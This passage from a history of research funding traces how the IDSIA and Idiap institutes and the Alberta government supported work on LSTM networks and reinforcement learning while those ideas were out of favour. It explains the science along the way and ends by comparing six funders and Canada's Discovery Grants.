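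IDSIA first worked on human language and expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Both subjects were close to symbolic AI. In Canton Ticino's *sostegno del Cantone alla ricerca scientifica dell’Istituto Dalle Molle* (1998), a committee of the cantonal parliament explained why IDSIA changed direction. The bodies that reviewed its federal subsidy thought its linguistics duplicated the work in Geneva, and it also needed subjects that suited joint research with industry, so it moved to machine learning, in which a program learns from data. The reviewers had no evident interest in neural networks, but their objection helped to move IDSIA towards them just before most experts gave up on them. Jürgen Schmidhuber arrived from Munich in 1995.

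### Who paid for IDSIA

IDSIA received public money from its first year. The Swiss Confederation gave it a fixed annual subsidy and from 1989 required the canton to match it. The city of Lugano lent it a building free of charge. The fixed subsidies, in thousands of Swiss francs (CHF), were as follows.

| Years | Confederation, per year | Canton, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 150 | 0 |
| 1989–1990 | 300 | 300 |
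| 1991–1994 | 300 | 600 |
| 1995–1999 | 300 | 300 |

They add up to about CHF 8 million over twelve years. The foundation's share is harder to establish. Canton Ticino's government said in March 1998 that the foundation had invested "several million" francs in starting its institutes, but gave no separate figure for IDSIA. By then the foundation had evidently stopped paying the running costs, because the parliamentary committee counted only the canton and the Confederation as sources of fixed income. The foundation's support therefore lasted less than ten years, and over the whole period the public bodies very probably gave IDSIA more than the foundation did.

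Public money was not safe either. In 1991 the canton doubled its contribution because it expected the Confederation to do the same. The Confederation did not. In 1995, the year Schmidhuber arrived, the canton was short of money and cut its contribution back to CHF 300,000, which reduced IDSIA's fixed income by a third.

IDSIA had already come close to shutting in 1993. Mauro Martinoni, then the canton's official for university studies, recalled that it had a good name in the rest of Switzerland but a poor one in Ticino, and that "the idea was to close it down". He went to inspect it, and two of the researchers, Lepori and Luca Maria Gambardella, gave him hope for the place, and it stayed open. The canton also had a financial reason to be careful, because the Confederation's subsidy of CHF 300,000 a year depended on the canton's own and would have ended if IDSIA closed.

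Competitive grants made up the rest. In 1998 IDSIA had five permanent employees, who filled only three and a half full-time posts between them, and fourteen researchers on project money. Projects brought in more than CHF 600,000 that year, against CHF 600,000 in fixed subsidies, so just over half of the budget was competitive. The projects then running were worth CHF 1,755,000 over their remaining lives:

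- CHF 880,000 from the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's main funder of basic research
- CHF 450,000 from the European Union
- CHF 350,000 from the federal innovation agency
- CHF 75,000 from companies

Nearly nine-tenths of this money would run out by the end of 1999. IDSIA had applications worth another CHF 1.43 million under review, but the committee warned that funders accept only some applications and usually reduce the budgets of those they accept.

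This was much more precarious than the Gatsby unit's core funding, which began in the same year and was worth about four times IDSIA's fixed income. If IDSIA's grant applications failed, most of its scientists would lose their salaries.

The Confederation renewed its subsidy in 1995 on condition that the canton work out how to bring IDSIA into Ticino's new higher education system. The canton considered both new schools, USI and SUPSI, and ruled out another private foundation. IDSIA joined SUPSI on 1 January 2000, with an agreement that let it work with USI too. Integration cost the canton more than independence had, because the Confederation would pay a third of net costs instead of half, and IDSIA would have to leave its free building for premises that cost about CHF 150,000 a year.

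The committee also discussed the institute's name. The foundation wanted to keep "Dalle Molle", but some people thought "artificial intelligence" was out of date and no longer described what the institute did. The committee chose "IDSIA", because the acronym had become a mark of quality, with the full name in brackets after the word "formerly". In 1998 even the government that was rescuing the institute was unsure about the term "artificial intelligence". The full name has since come back into use, and IDSIA had 130 staff in 2023.

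### Idiap, the institute that stayed independent

In November 1996 Idiap took the route that Ticino had ruled out and became a foundation of its own, separate from Dalle Molle's. IDIAP's *Activity Report* (1997) lists the members as the city of Martigny, the canton of Valais, the Confederation, the national telephone company, the federal polytechnic in Lausanne and the University of Geneva. The first four also gave Idiap long-term support, and a lottery added an annual grant. Because several members paid, no single one could close the institute by withdrawing its support, although each could still reduce its own share.

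At the time of the handover, Idiap's first director had left, searches for a successor had failed, and an interim committee was running the institute while negotiating its legal status, according to the Dalle Molle Foundation's tribute to Hervé Bourlard. He became director that month and stayed for thirty years. Idiap then had about ten researchers and now has more than 180 employees, according to Idiap's *Our History*. When the Swiss government chose it to lead a national research centre, it was the only institute outside a university or polytechnic chosen to do so, according to IDIAP's *Rapport annuel 2004* (2004).

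Independence did not make Idiap more committed to neural networks. At the end of 1996 it renamed its Neural Networks group the Machine Learning group, because it wanted practical problems to drive the work "instead of being driven by one single research paradigm". This was reasonable, since neural networks were then losing to other methods. Idiap's researchers later helped neural networks in another way by writing Torch, a free software library, in 2002. PyTorch, now one of the standard tools for building neural networks, descends from it.

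IDSIA had less secure finances than Idiap but kept working on neural networks while Idiap broadened its interests. The difference was probably due to the people involved, as neither institute's legal form explains what its researchers chose to study. Schmidhuber cared about one kind of network and led research at IDSIA for decades, and Gambardella says that IDSIA always worked "in full scientific autonomy".

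### Why ordinary recurrent networks forget

An ordinary neural network treats each input separately. A *recurrent* network works through a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, and carries its state from each step to the next. In principle it can use anything it has seen earlier, but in practice it learns to use only the recent past.

The reason lies in backpropagation. To train a recurrent network, the researcher treats each step as a layer and sends the error backwards from the last step to the first. At every step back, the error passes through the network's connection to itself and is multiplied by some factor. Suppose the network makes a mistake at step 101 because it did not use something it saw at step 1, and the factor is 0.9 each time. After 10 steps back, 35 per cent of the error signal is left. After 50 steps, half of one per cent is left, and after 100 steps it is

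0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027

or less than three parts in a hundred thousand. An event 10 steps before the mistake therefore affects the learning about 13,000 times as strongly as one 100 steps before. The network still adjusts its weights, but it does so almost entirely in response to recent events.

A factor slightly above 1 is no better, because 1.1¹⁰⁰ is nearly 14,000 and the corrections become far too large. The factor would have to stay almost exactly 1, which is not possible with ordinary units. The factor is the connection's weight multiplied by the slope of the unit's response. In the S-shaped response then common, the slope is never more than a quarter, so any weight smaller than 4 gives a factor below 1. A very large weight does not help much, since it tends to push the unit to the flat ends of the S, where the slope is close to zero.

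### The protected cell

LSTM gives the network a separate memory cell that connects to itself with a fixed weight of 1 and no S-shaped response. The error can pass back through this cell for 100 steps without weakening, since 1¹⁰⁰ is 1.

A cell like this needs protection, because otherwise every new input would change what it stores. LSTM therefore has *gates*, which are small units that learn when to let information through. Each gives a number between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). In the 1997 version, if *c* is the content of the cell, *g* the new information and *i* the input gate, the content at step *t* is

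c(t) = c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

and an output gate decides when the rest of the network can see it. Suppose the network has to remember that a bracket was opened so that it can close it 100 steps later. At the bracket the input gate opens and the cell's content goes from 0 to 1. For the next 99 steps the input gate stays closed, so the equation adds nothing and the content remains 1. Then the output gate opens and the network produces the closing bracket. Nobody programs the gates to do this. They learn it from the errors, which now reach the moment when the bracket appeared.

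The first version had a weakness. On a long stream with no clear breaks, such as continuous speech, the cell kept adding new information to old and its content could grow without limit. In 2000 Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins, all at IDSIA, published a third gate, the *forget gate* *f*:

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

When *f* is near 0, the cell loses nearly all its content. When *f* is 0.99, the cell holds 37 per cent of its content after 100 steps. This reintroduces some of the shrinking that the original design removed, but the network can learn how much to forget and when. Almost every later LSTM has used the forget gate.

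### From a student's thesis to the telephone

Sepp Hochreiter worked out why recurrent networks forget in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, supervised by Schmidhuber. The thesis was in German and few people read it. Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) ranks it among the most important documents in the history of machine learning. He is an interested party, but Hochreiter's basic finding has good independent support. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published their own analysis of the same problem in 1994, and in 2001 Bengio and Frasconi wrote a chapter on it with Hochreiter and Schmidhuber.

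The two Munich researchers described LSTM in a technical report in 1995. By their own account, the NIPS conference rejected it that year. But NIPS accepted a shorter paper in 1996, and the journal *Neural Computation* published the full one in 1997. Schmidhuber's complaint of neglect is stronger for the years that followed, when hardly anybody outside his circle used LSTM.

There were ordinary reasons for this neglect besides prejudice. The 1997 tests were artificial puzzles. In one, the network read a long list of numbers and had to give the sum of the two marked ones hundreds of steps later. LSTM could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps, which no rival could do reliably, but it was slow to train on the computers of the day. Speech engineers already had statistical models that recognised real words and had been improved over many years, so they could accept LSTM's results and still see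 no reason to switch.

Follow-up work slowly removed these objections. To train a network on speech, researchers had needed to mark where each sound began and ended. In 2006 Alex Graves and colleagues at IDSIA and in Munich published a method that made this unnecessary. At each step the network outputs a letter or a blank, and a rule merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. With four steps, "ccat", "caat" and "catt" all become "cat". Training raises the combined probability of every sequence that leads to the right word, so the researcher needs only the recording and its transcript.

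In 2009 Graves's LSTM networks won three contests in reading connected handwriting, in French, Arabic and Farsi. By Schmidhuber's count his groups won nine international contests between 2009 and 2012, but they won those of 2011 and 2012, including the traffic-sign contest, with a different kind of network that processed still images and had no memory cells. Those later wins are evidence that neural networks in general were reviving, but only the handwriting contests are evidence for LSTM.

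Graves then went to work with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto. In 2013 the two of them and Abdel-rahman Mohamed reported that stacked LSTM layers had achieved the lowest error rate yet, 17.7 per cent, on a standard test of recognising speech sounds. Google used LSTM for voice search in 2015 and for translation in 2016. USI's *A new ERC Grant for research in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) says LSTM was on more than two billion smartphones by then. The page announces a European Research Council grant to Schmidhuber, so USI had good reason to choose an impressive figure, but Google's use of LSTM makes the order of magnitude believable.

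Other researchers seldom cited the 1997 LSTM paper in its first decade. Google Scholar now lists more than 100,000 citations, nearly all from after 2012. Schmidhuber's claim that LSTM became the most cited neural network of the twentieth century is probably right. Since 2017 another design, the transformer, has replaced LSTM in most language software.

### What the foundation paid for

Dalle Molle's foundation did not directly pay for any of the main steps. Hochreiter wrote his thesis as a student at a German public university. The 1997 paper acknowledges a grant from the German Research Foundation, Germany's equivalent of the SNSF. By then Schmidhuber was in Lugano, and the paper gives his address as Corso Elvezia 36, the building the city lent to IDSIA. The SNSF paid for the work on the forget gate and supported the 2006 method. Google and other companies paid to turn LSTM into products.

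The foundation's contribution was IDSIA itself. In the 1990s Ticino was only beginning to build its university, and Schmidhuber would have had little reason to go there without an AI institute. He would probably have found a job elsewhere, and LSTM already existed in outline when he moved. But IDSIA gave him a place to apply for grants and train students. One of those students, Shane Legg, later helped to found DeepMind, according to IDSIA.

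The SNSF's reviewers approved grants for work on LSTM in the late 1990s, when most experts had written off neural networks, even though peer review usually follows opinion. The innovation agency could hardly have done the same. Scaroni and Fischbach (2001), in *La ricerca alla SUPSI periodo 1998-2000*, explain that it required business partners to carry at least half of a project's cost, and few companies in 1998 had any use for LSTM. But the agency's money helped Schmidhuber indirectly. Gambardella's group, at the same institute, worked on scheduling and routing problems using programs modelled on the way ants find short paths, and companies understood what those programs were for. Because of this work, the canton could see practical benefits from an institute where other people were studying memory cells.

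A donor who wants to copy Dalle Molle would do best to copy the early arrangements with public bodies. The Confederation and the city were contributing within a year of IDSIA's opening, and the canton joined them in 1989, so when the foundation withdrew they only had to keep contributing. But each government's payment depended on another's, so one withdrawal could have ended the rest. And to become permanent, IDSIA had to join the university system, which Dalle Molle had wanted his researchers to avoid.

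His foundation could not rescue IDSIA or Idiap today. It now awards prizes to projects that already have funding, and these prizes can total at most CHF 20,000 a year, according to USI's *Dalle Molle Foundation*.

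## Alberta and reinforcement learning

The province of Alberta paid for Richard Sutton's research on reinforcement learning from 2003 to 2018. By 2003 the modern form of reinforcement learning was 26 years old, and the US Air Force, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and two telephone companies had already supported the people who developed it. But when Alberta made its offer, Sutton had left his last job and was in remission from a dangerous cancer, and the province's funding lasted until reinforcement learning was famous.

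### An Air Force scientist's theory

Reinforcement learning is one of the oldest ideas in AI. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that would learn from signals of pleasure and pain, and in the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a program that improved at checkers by playing against itself. Most researchers then moved on to other methods, and Barto (2019) argues in *Reinforcement Learning* that some did so without noticing. A perceptron learns from examples labelled with the right answer, so it can work out how far off it was. A program that learns by trial and error gets only a score, which doesn't tell it what it should have done instead. People use the word "error" in both cases, so researchers who had switched to correcting errors believed they were still studying trial and error.

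The revival began with Harry Klopf, a senior scientist at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Klopf thought that living things, and even single brain cells, seek as much pleasure as possible, whereas physiologists generally held that living things seek equilibrium. In 1977 the Air Force Office of Scientific Research began paying three professors at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to find out whether his theory, which the university now describes as a "crazy idea", had any merit. The professors hired Andrew Barto, who had recently finished his doctorate. Sutton, a psychology graduate, soon joined him as a student.

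The Air Force asked only for annual reports and a final report. Barto recalls in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* that he was under no pressure to publish, attend faculty meetings or go to conferences, and that the professors soon gave the "novices" nearly complete freedom. They could also criticise the theory they had been hired to assess. They rejected parts of it but decided that learning from reward was a neglected subject worth pursuing.

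Barto's two accounts don't give the size of the grant. It supported one postdoctoral researcher and, in time, two research assistants, so it was probably closer in size to an Office of Naval Research grant than to a DARPA one. He wrote the second account for a series on federal research funding, after he and Sutton had won a major prize for this work, so he had good reason to praise the arrangement. He also admits that other researchers rarely cited the results at first, as one would expect for an out-of-favour subject.

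The NSF funded the next stage through its division for electrical, communications and cyber systems. Barto's group tried to connect reinforcement learning with the established mathematics of control engineering so that control engineers would take an interest. As with the San Diego group's work on neural networks, a neighbouring discipline was willing to fund research that most AI researchers ignored.

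### Learning before the game is over

Sutton's 1984 thesis dealt with the delay between an action and its reward. His method, *temporal-difference learning*, corrects each prediction towards the next one, so a program can learn during a game as well as at the end. Peter Dayan and his colleagues later matched the algorithm to the activity of dopamine cells.

Suppose a program keeps losing games that pass through positions A, B and C, in that order. It starts by estimating an even chance of winning from each. After every move, it shifts its estimate for the previous position halfway towards its estimate for the new one. When it loses after C, it shifts its estimate for C halfway towards zero.

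| Estimated chance of winning | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one loss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| After two losses | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| After three losses | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The first loss changes only C, the second also changes B, and the third also changes A. If the program keeps losing, it learns that A is dangerous without being told which move was the mistake. Samuel's checkers program had used a similar method, and Barto was surprised that his student had improved on it. In 1983 the two of them and Charles Anderson used a predictor of this kind in a program that learned to balance a pole. Its only feedback was a penalty when the pole fell.

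### Why Sutton was free to move

Sutton worked in company laboratories for about 13 of the 19 years between his doctorate and his move to Canada. According to iCORE's *Dr Richard Sutton*, the announcement of his Alberta chair, he spent nine years at the telephone company GTE, where he led a project on "connectionist" machine learning. Neural networks were booming in the late 1980s, so the label probably made it easier to work on reinforcement learning there. He returned to Massachusetts as a research scientist from 1995 to 1998, and at the end of that time he and Barto published their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. From 1998 to 2002 he worked at AT&T's laboratories in New Jersey.

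Why Sutton left AT&T is unclear, since iCORE's biography gives only the dates. *Edmonton AI guru Rich Sutton has lost his DeepMind* (Kennedy-Glans, 2023) reports that the University of Alberta invited him when very little US funding remained for ideas like his. His objection to George W. Bush's foreign policy was the deciding factor in his move.

His illness made hiring him risky. An aggressive melanoma had spread to his major organs, including his brain, and he had had four major operations. The cancer was in remission when he arrived, but the tumours came back. The University of Alberta's *Unexpected Insights From an AI Rock Star* recounts that he told his first class in 2003 he might not live to finish the course. Doctors in Edmonton treated him with a new round of chemotherapy, the tumours were last visible in 2004, and he stopped treatment in 2005. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist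 who later became dean of science, called the appointment a bit of a gamble, "and it was a brilliant one".

The risk was greater because the grant was for Sutton personally. When Geoffrey Hinton left London, the Gatsby unit kept its money and its other professors. Alberta had some protection because Edmonton already had a strong machine learning group, but nobody there could have replaced Sutton as a leader in reinforcement learning.

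### Two provincial bodies

The money for machine learning in Edmonton came from two bodies that the provincial government had set up. The Informatics Circle of Research Excellence (iCORE), created in October 1999, paid universities to recruit professors in computing, communications and related subjects. The Alberta Ingenuity Fund followed in 2000, with an endowment of C$500 million for science and engineering of all kinds.

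Alberta could afford such an endowment because of its oil and gas revenue. Since 1976 the province had put part of this revenue into a savings fund, according to the Government of Alberta's *Alberta Heritage Savings Trust Fund 2005 Annual Report* (2005). The province had also created a C$300 million medical research endowment in 1980, and by 2002 it had grown to more than C$1 billion. The Ingenuity Fund was meant to support the rest of science in the same way.

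The fund used its first competition to choose research centres. Research Money's *Alberta begins long process of building province's future research strengths* reported that 26 groups sent letters of intent and ten made full proposals. An advisory council of twelve scientists, none from an Alberta institution, chose two centres, one for carbohydrate science and one for machine learning. Each would get C$1.2 million in its first year and about C$7 million over five years. Four researchers at the University of Alberta founded the machine learning centre in 2002. It later became the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, or Amii.

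William Bridger, the fund's president, said he was aiming at "economic diversification 20 years from now" and that the centre would lay the foundations of an AI industry. This was a good forecast. But he also said that quality was the only criterion, and the centre began with bioinformatics and computer games. Reinforcement learning became a central part of its work only when Sutton arrived.

In early 2010 the province merged both bodies with the Alberta Research Council and a nanotechnology agency to form Alberta Innovates – Technology Futures, one of four corporations that replaced eleven older organisations. In November 2016 the government combined the four into one, as Canadian Biomass Magazine's *Alberta launches single Alberta Innovates* (2016) reported. Sutton's chair therefore had three funders in fifteen years, and it continued for eight years after the 2010 merger ended the organisation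 that had created it.

### C$600,000 a year

The first grant was C$600,000 a year for five years, or C$3 million. iCORE called this roughly half of the total budget of C$6.75 million, although it was 44 per cent. The university contributed about C$540,000 a year, or C$2.7 million. The remaining sum of just over C$1 million came from other sources, probably including federal money, since one team member, Dale Schuurmans, held a federal Canada Research Chair.

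The full team was to have 18 people:

- Sutton as director, and Schuurmans
- two associated professors
- ten graduate students
- two postdoctoral researchers
- two programmers or technicians

This works out at C$75,000 a year per person. Alberta's share alone was larger than the C$500,000 a year that CIFAR began spending on its entire neural computation programme in 2004, and Sutton could use the Alberta money for salaries and students as well as equipment. Brown reports in *Rich Sutton honoured by world's oldest national scientific institution* that Michael Bowling, who arrived in Edmonton the same year, remembered Sutton spreading the money among his colleagues.

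Alberta Innovates puts the chair's total at C$8.8 million between 2003 and 2018. If the first five years cost C$3 million as planned, or C$600,000 a year, the next ten cost C$5.8 million, or C$580,000 a year. So the province paid almost the same amount throughout, while a rise of about 30 per cent in Canadian prices reduced its value.

iCORE had not expected to pay for so long. Its rules allowed grants of two to five years, with one renewal after a fresh competition, and every proposal had to include a plan for what would happen when the money stopped. Fifteen years is three full terms. iCORE's successor must have granted an exception or dropped the limit, and whichever it did was more patient than the original policy.

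The machine learning centre received more. In a statement marking Sutton's election to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, Alberta Innovates said it had invested over C$35 million in the centre since 2002. The statement came nearly two decades after the centre opened, so the average was somewhat under C$2 million a year, compared with C$1.4 million a year under the first five-year award.

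### A strong recruit in a broad field

Alberta funded reinforcement learning as part of a wider effort to support exceptional researchers, not to rescue the field. iCORE described its principle as "exceptional people produce exceptional results" and set up more than 24 chairs, in subjects that included wireless communications and quantum computing. Among the first chairholders were three professors of wireless technology in Calgary, who shared C$8 million over five years (Research Money's *iCORE helps fund wireless research appointments* (2001)). The province announced Sutton's chair together with one in quantum information and three visiting professorships. Government of Alberta's *Alberta universities taking the lead in information science* (2003) explained his subject to the public using the example of an elevator that adapts to how people use it.

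iCORE's criteria for its chairs also put the researcher ahead of the research proposal. The first criterion was the candidate's excellence, the second was the team's, and the third was the chance of attracting other good researchers. The scientific merit of the proposed research was part of the fourth. Chairs were supposed to be in the top 5 per cent of their field, and Sutton clearly was, whatever people thought of the field. A reviewer could approve Sutton's appointment because he had written the standard textbook, without believing that reinforcement learning had a great future.

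Alberta's approach differed from that of Charles Smith at the System Development Foundation, who looked for work that others would not pay for. Alberta was competing for talent with richer places, and it could hope to attract a well-known scientist whose subject was unfashionable in the United States. A panel asked by the province to name the most promising branches of computing in 2003 would probably not have put reinforcement learning near the top.

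### Payments in bad years

Alberta was an unlikely source of counter-cyclical funding because the province depended on oil revenue, and it added to the Ingenuity Fund when that revenue was high. In 2005 it promised another C$500 million and paid the first C$100 million that November. Peter Hackett, the fund's president, had no timetable for the rest. Research Money's *Alberta Ingenuity Fund may use new funding* (2005) reported that the remaining payments would depend on oil and gas prices and the size of the province's surplus.

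The fund's spending was much steadier than its income. From 2004 a law limited each year's payout to 4.5 per cent of the endowment's average value over the previous three years. Each C$100 million added to the endowment therefore raised the limit by C$1.5 million in the first year, C$3 million in the second and the full C$4.5 million in the third. A fall in the endowment would have lowered the limit just as gradually. The fund could also carry any unused allowance forward.

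The returns in the table and the payouts for 2005 and 2006 come from Alberta Finance's *Alberta Heritage Science and Engineering Research Endowment Fund Financial Statements* (2006). The payouts for 2003 and 2004 come from *Alberta Heritage Science and Engineering Research Endowment Fund* (2004), an earlier set of accounts.

| Year to March | Return on investments | Paid out for research |
|---|---|---|
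| 2003 | −10.2% | C$6.3 million |
| 2004 | 22.5% | C$10.4 million |
| 2005 | 6.7% | C$13.4 million |
| 2006 | 14.4% | C$18.0 million |

Payouts rose by nearly two-thirds after the worst year because the fund was new and had promised its first centres, which were still hiring, more money each year. The increase therefore doesn't show that the fund was spending counter-cyclically. It was more cautious about new promises. By late 2002 the endowment had fallen below C$430 million. The provincial auditor had asked how much the fund was allowed to spend, and Bridger could not announce a second competition until that was settled. Even in 2005/06 the fund paid out only C$18 million of the C$30.3 million that the law allowed.

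iCORE funded Sutton's chair, and its grants did not come out of the Ingenuity endowment. Alberta Innovates has published only totals for the chair, so its funding can't be compared with the oil price year by year. If each term lasted five years, the renewals fell in 2008 and 2013. Oil reached a record price in the summer of 2008 and crashed that autumn, and it crashed again in late 2014. Both times, the province had probably committed itself to the next five years shortly before its income dropped. This was lucky, but it also shows how a multi-year grant can carry a researcher through a bad year without anyone having to make a brave decision.

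The 2010 budget is the best direct evidence of what the province did under financial pressure. Alberta expected a deficit of C$4.7 billion and gave its new research corporations C$188 million, less than the organisations they replaced had received. An official said that their base budgets were "generally not affected", and Research Money's *Alberta Budget provides $188 million to fund Alberta Innovates corporations* (2010) attributed most of the fall to the end of two programmes. But the same budget withdrew C$20 million that the University of Alberta was to spend on new and growing programmes, and the university was considering layoffs. It had originally given Sutton's group almost as much as iCORE had, so one of his two main funders was short of money even though the other's funding was steady.

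The second crash came during the last years of the chair. In the Government of Alberta's *Heritage Fund 2015-16 Annual Report* (2016), the finance minister acknowledged that the province's revenue depended heavily on oil. The province still paid for the chair until 2018. On this evidence, Alberta was a patient funder that maintained its support in bad times, rather than one that increased it when others withdrew.

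### Graduates, games and DeepMind

Sutton founded a reinforcement learning laboratory in Edmonton and supervised dozens of graduate students. The best known is David Silver, who took his doctorate with Sutton and Martin Müller and then led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. A University of Alberta press release, *U of A computing science professor & Amii fellow*, overstates the supervisors' role by listing them as developers of AlphaGo alongside Silver. Amii, which would also benefit from the credit, describes AlphaGo as DeepMind's program and claims only to have trained several of its leading researchers.

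In 2013 Bowling's group published a standard set of tests for reinforcement learning, based on dozens of old Atari games. These tests may have been as useful as any single graduate. Researchers could now try the same program on all the games, to check that it didn't just suit one of them, and compare their scores with other people's. DeepMind's first famous program, which learned to play these games, used the tests. Amii also counts Schaeffer's team solving checkers in 2007 as part of the history of reinforcement learning, although the team did it mainly by exhaustive search.

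In July 2017 DeepMind opened a laboratory in Edmonton, its first outside the United Kingdom, led by Sutton, Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company chose Edmonton because of its links with Sutton and the university. Schaeffer thought DeepMind would probably not have come without Sutton. If he was right, a provincial grant for one professor helped bring the company to Edmonton.

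DeepMind closed the laboratory in January 2023, during a wave of layoffs in the technology industry. Sutton told Kennedy-Glans that the closure would move the company away from reinforcement learning and towards large language models, and that he expected people to see this as a mistake in the long run. The work in Edmonton was also far from the company's main business. The Logic's *Why DeepMind Alberta won't be part of Google's AI future* lists logistics, water treatment and artificial limbs among its researchers' interests. The laboratory had lasted five and a half years, about a third as long as the province's support for Sutton.

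The closure did less harm than many people in Edmonton feared. Two and a half years later, The Logic found that start-ups founded by former staff together employed more people than the laboratory ever had. Sutton stayed and took a post at Keen Technologies, a company founded by the video-game programmer John Carmack. He also began looking for donors to support OpenMind Research, a non-profit network of researchers that would publish everything openly (Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton*). In March 2025 he and Barto won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

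It is hard to say how much of this depended on Alberta. Barto's laboratory in Massachusetts went on training students, and Silver or someone like him might well have learned the subject there. But in 2003 Sutton himself had no permanent post, US funding was scarce, and few employers would have hired a man whose cancer was likely to return. Alberta deserves little credit for the discoveries that won the Turing Award, because the textbook and the temporal-difference algorithm already existed. It deserves more credit for the people Sutton trained and for having a large group in Edmonton when companies wanted to hire.

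### Ottawa takes over

By the time Alberta's chair ended in 2018, the federal government had become a major funder. In 2017 it announced a national AI strategy built around three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Amii became an independent organisation that year. The 2021 federal budget committed up to another C$443.8 million to the strategy over ten years, according to Education News Canada (2026). CIFAR runs the part of the strategy that funds professors, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, and Sutton holds one. His provincial support therefore ended after reinforcement learning had become fashionable and other money was available, which is the best time for a patient funder to withdraw.

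The federal chairs are smaller than the one Alberta gave Sutton. In May 2026 CIFAR announced its last C$24 million, for 42 new or renewed chairs with five-year terms (Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors*). Each chair gets an average of about C$114,000 a year, less than a fifth of what iCORE paid Sutton in 2003, before adjusting for inflation. About three-quarters of the 42 positions are connected with Amii, including the renewed chairs of Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski. Many of the new ones went to people outside computer science, as Amii has been recruiting researchers who can apply AI in their own subjects. The centre that once helped reinforcement learning survive while it was out of favour now puts much of its effort into spreading a popular branch of AI.

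The announcement used up the C$162.2 million that CIFAR had to spend on chairs, and the programme had not been renewed. In July 2025 CIFAR and the three institutes had asked the government for another C$186 million to extend it to 2036. Ottawa did not agree, and said it would update the whole national strategy instead. In May 2026 the update was still a few weeks away, so even in a boom the institutes were waiting for a political decision. Elissa Strome, who directs the strategy at CIFAR, said there was no gap because every existing chair had money until at least March 2027, but she admitted that without the government's continuing interest "we would be in trouble". Sutton's renewed chair runs to 2031, so his own funding no longer depends on that decision.

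## The six funders compared, and the choice between many small grants and a few large ones

The table answers the five questions for each of the six funders. The CIFAR row covers the programme that began in 2004.

| Funder | Source of the money | Size beside other income | Length of the promise | Who decided | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Naval Research (ONR) | US Navy's research budget | Typically $40,000–50,000 in the 1960s; Rosenblatt's main support at Ithaca | No long promise on record; one contract ran eleven years | A programme officer | About 1970, probably because Congress restricted military research |
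| System Development Foundation | Sale of a software company for over $60 million | About $176,000 a year for Hinton, on top of a university post | A few years at a time | Director chose, experts reviewed, trustees approved | Closed on purpose in 1988 |
| CIFAR | Mostly governments, plus donors | C$500,000 a year for about fifteen people with salaries and other grants | Five years at a time | CIFAR, on one adviser's recommendation | Still running |
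| Gatsby | One living donor | £1 million a year at first, the core income of a whole unit | Ten years, then blocks of about five | Donor and trustees | Still running |
| Dalle Molle Foundation | One living donor | Probably less than Swiss public bodies gave | No term on record; under ten years in practice | The donor | Stopped by 1998; public bodies carried on |
| Alberta | Provincial budget, dependent on oil | C$600,000 a year, 44 per cent of the group's planned budget | Five years at a time, fifteen in all | Provincial agency, judging the person first | 2018, when federal money was available |

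All six funders paid a person or a group for a general line of work, and none asked for a finished product. Nearly all the grantees had other income too, such as a university salary or a public subsidy. The Gatsby unit came closest to relying on a single funder.

The funders had different reasons for paying. Only the System Development Foundation went looking for work that others would not fund. ONR and Alberta backed strong scientists, CIFAR's adviser liked the ambition of Hinton's group, and the two private donors were interested in the brain and in language. None of these reasons depended on most AI experts thinking well of neural networks or reinforcement learning, so the money could continue when they did not.

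Gatsby made the longest firm promise, of ten years. Alberta and ONR paid for longer, but neither Sutton nor Rosenblatt could have counted on that. CIFAR, Gatsby and Alberta were still paying when opinion turned in favour of the research. The other three had stopped long before, though the Swiss institute survived on public money. The table leaves out any similar funders that backed ideas that failed.

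The six cases also do not show whether an out-of-favour idea survives better on *base funding* (modest grants to many researchers for their general programme of work) or on a few large grants. Hinton had both kinds of support, so his career cannot settle the question. But Canada has run a large base-funding scheme for decades, and researchers have studied its results.

### Canada's Discovery Grants

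NSERC, Canada's science council, gives Discovery Grants to university researchers for ongoing programmes with long-term goals rather than a short-term project, according to the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2026). Reviewers judge the researcher's record, the merit of the programme and the training of students. The researcher can change direction without asking permission, because the grant is not tied to one experiment.

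The grants are small and normally last five years. New researchers received an average of C$26,191 a year in 2015, according to NSERC's *2015 Competition Statistics* (2015). NSERC awarded Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto C$155,000 over five years, or C$31,000 a year, according to its official record, *Evaluating and Improving Deep Neural Networks* (2017). That annual amount might pay for one graduate student and some travel.

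Most applicants get one. In a presentation of the 2025 results, NSERC (2025) counted 3,375 applications and 2,125 awards, a success rate of 63 per cent. The rate depends heavily on whether the applicant already has a grant:

| Applicants in 2025 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Early-career researchers | 57% |
| Established, first renewal | 69% |
| Established, later renewal | 81% |
| Established, without a current grant | 38% |

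At these rates, a newcomer has about a 32 per cent chance (0.57 × 0.69 × 0.81) of winning a first grant and renewing it twice without a break, for a total of fifteen years of support. The chance is presumably lower in an out-of-favour subject. The scheme is much better at keeping current grant holders than at readmitting former ones, so a researcher who loses a grant while the subject is out of favour may struggle to return even after opinion improves.

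Hinton has praised the scheme. In an account of his prizes, NSERC says it supported his research from 1986 to 2017 and that he has often described the freedom to follow curiosity as central to Canada's breakthroughs in AI. The Walrus paraphrases him as crediting NSERC with the foresight to fund work with no obvious industrial use. According to the transcript at openparliament.ca, NSERC's president told a parliamentary committee that Hinton had publicly thanked the council for supporting him when his work was very theoretical, and added, "We give fairly small grants".

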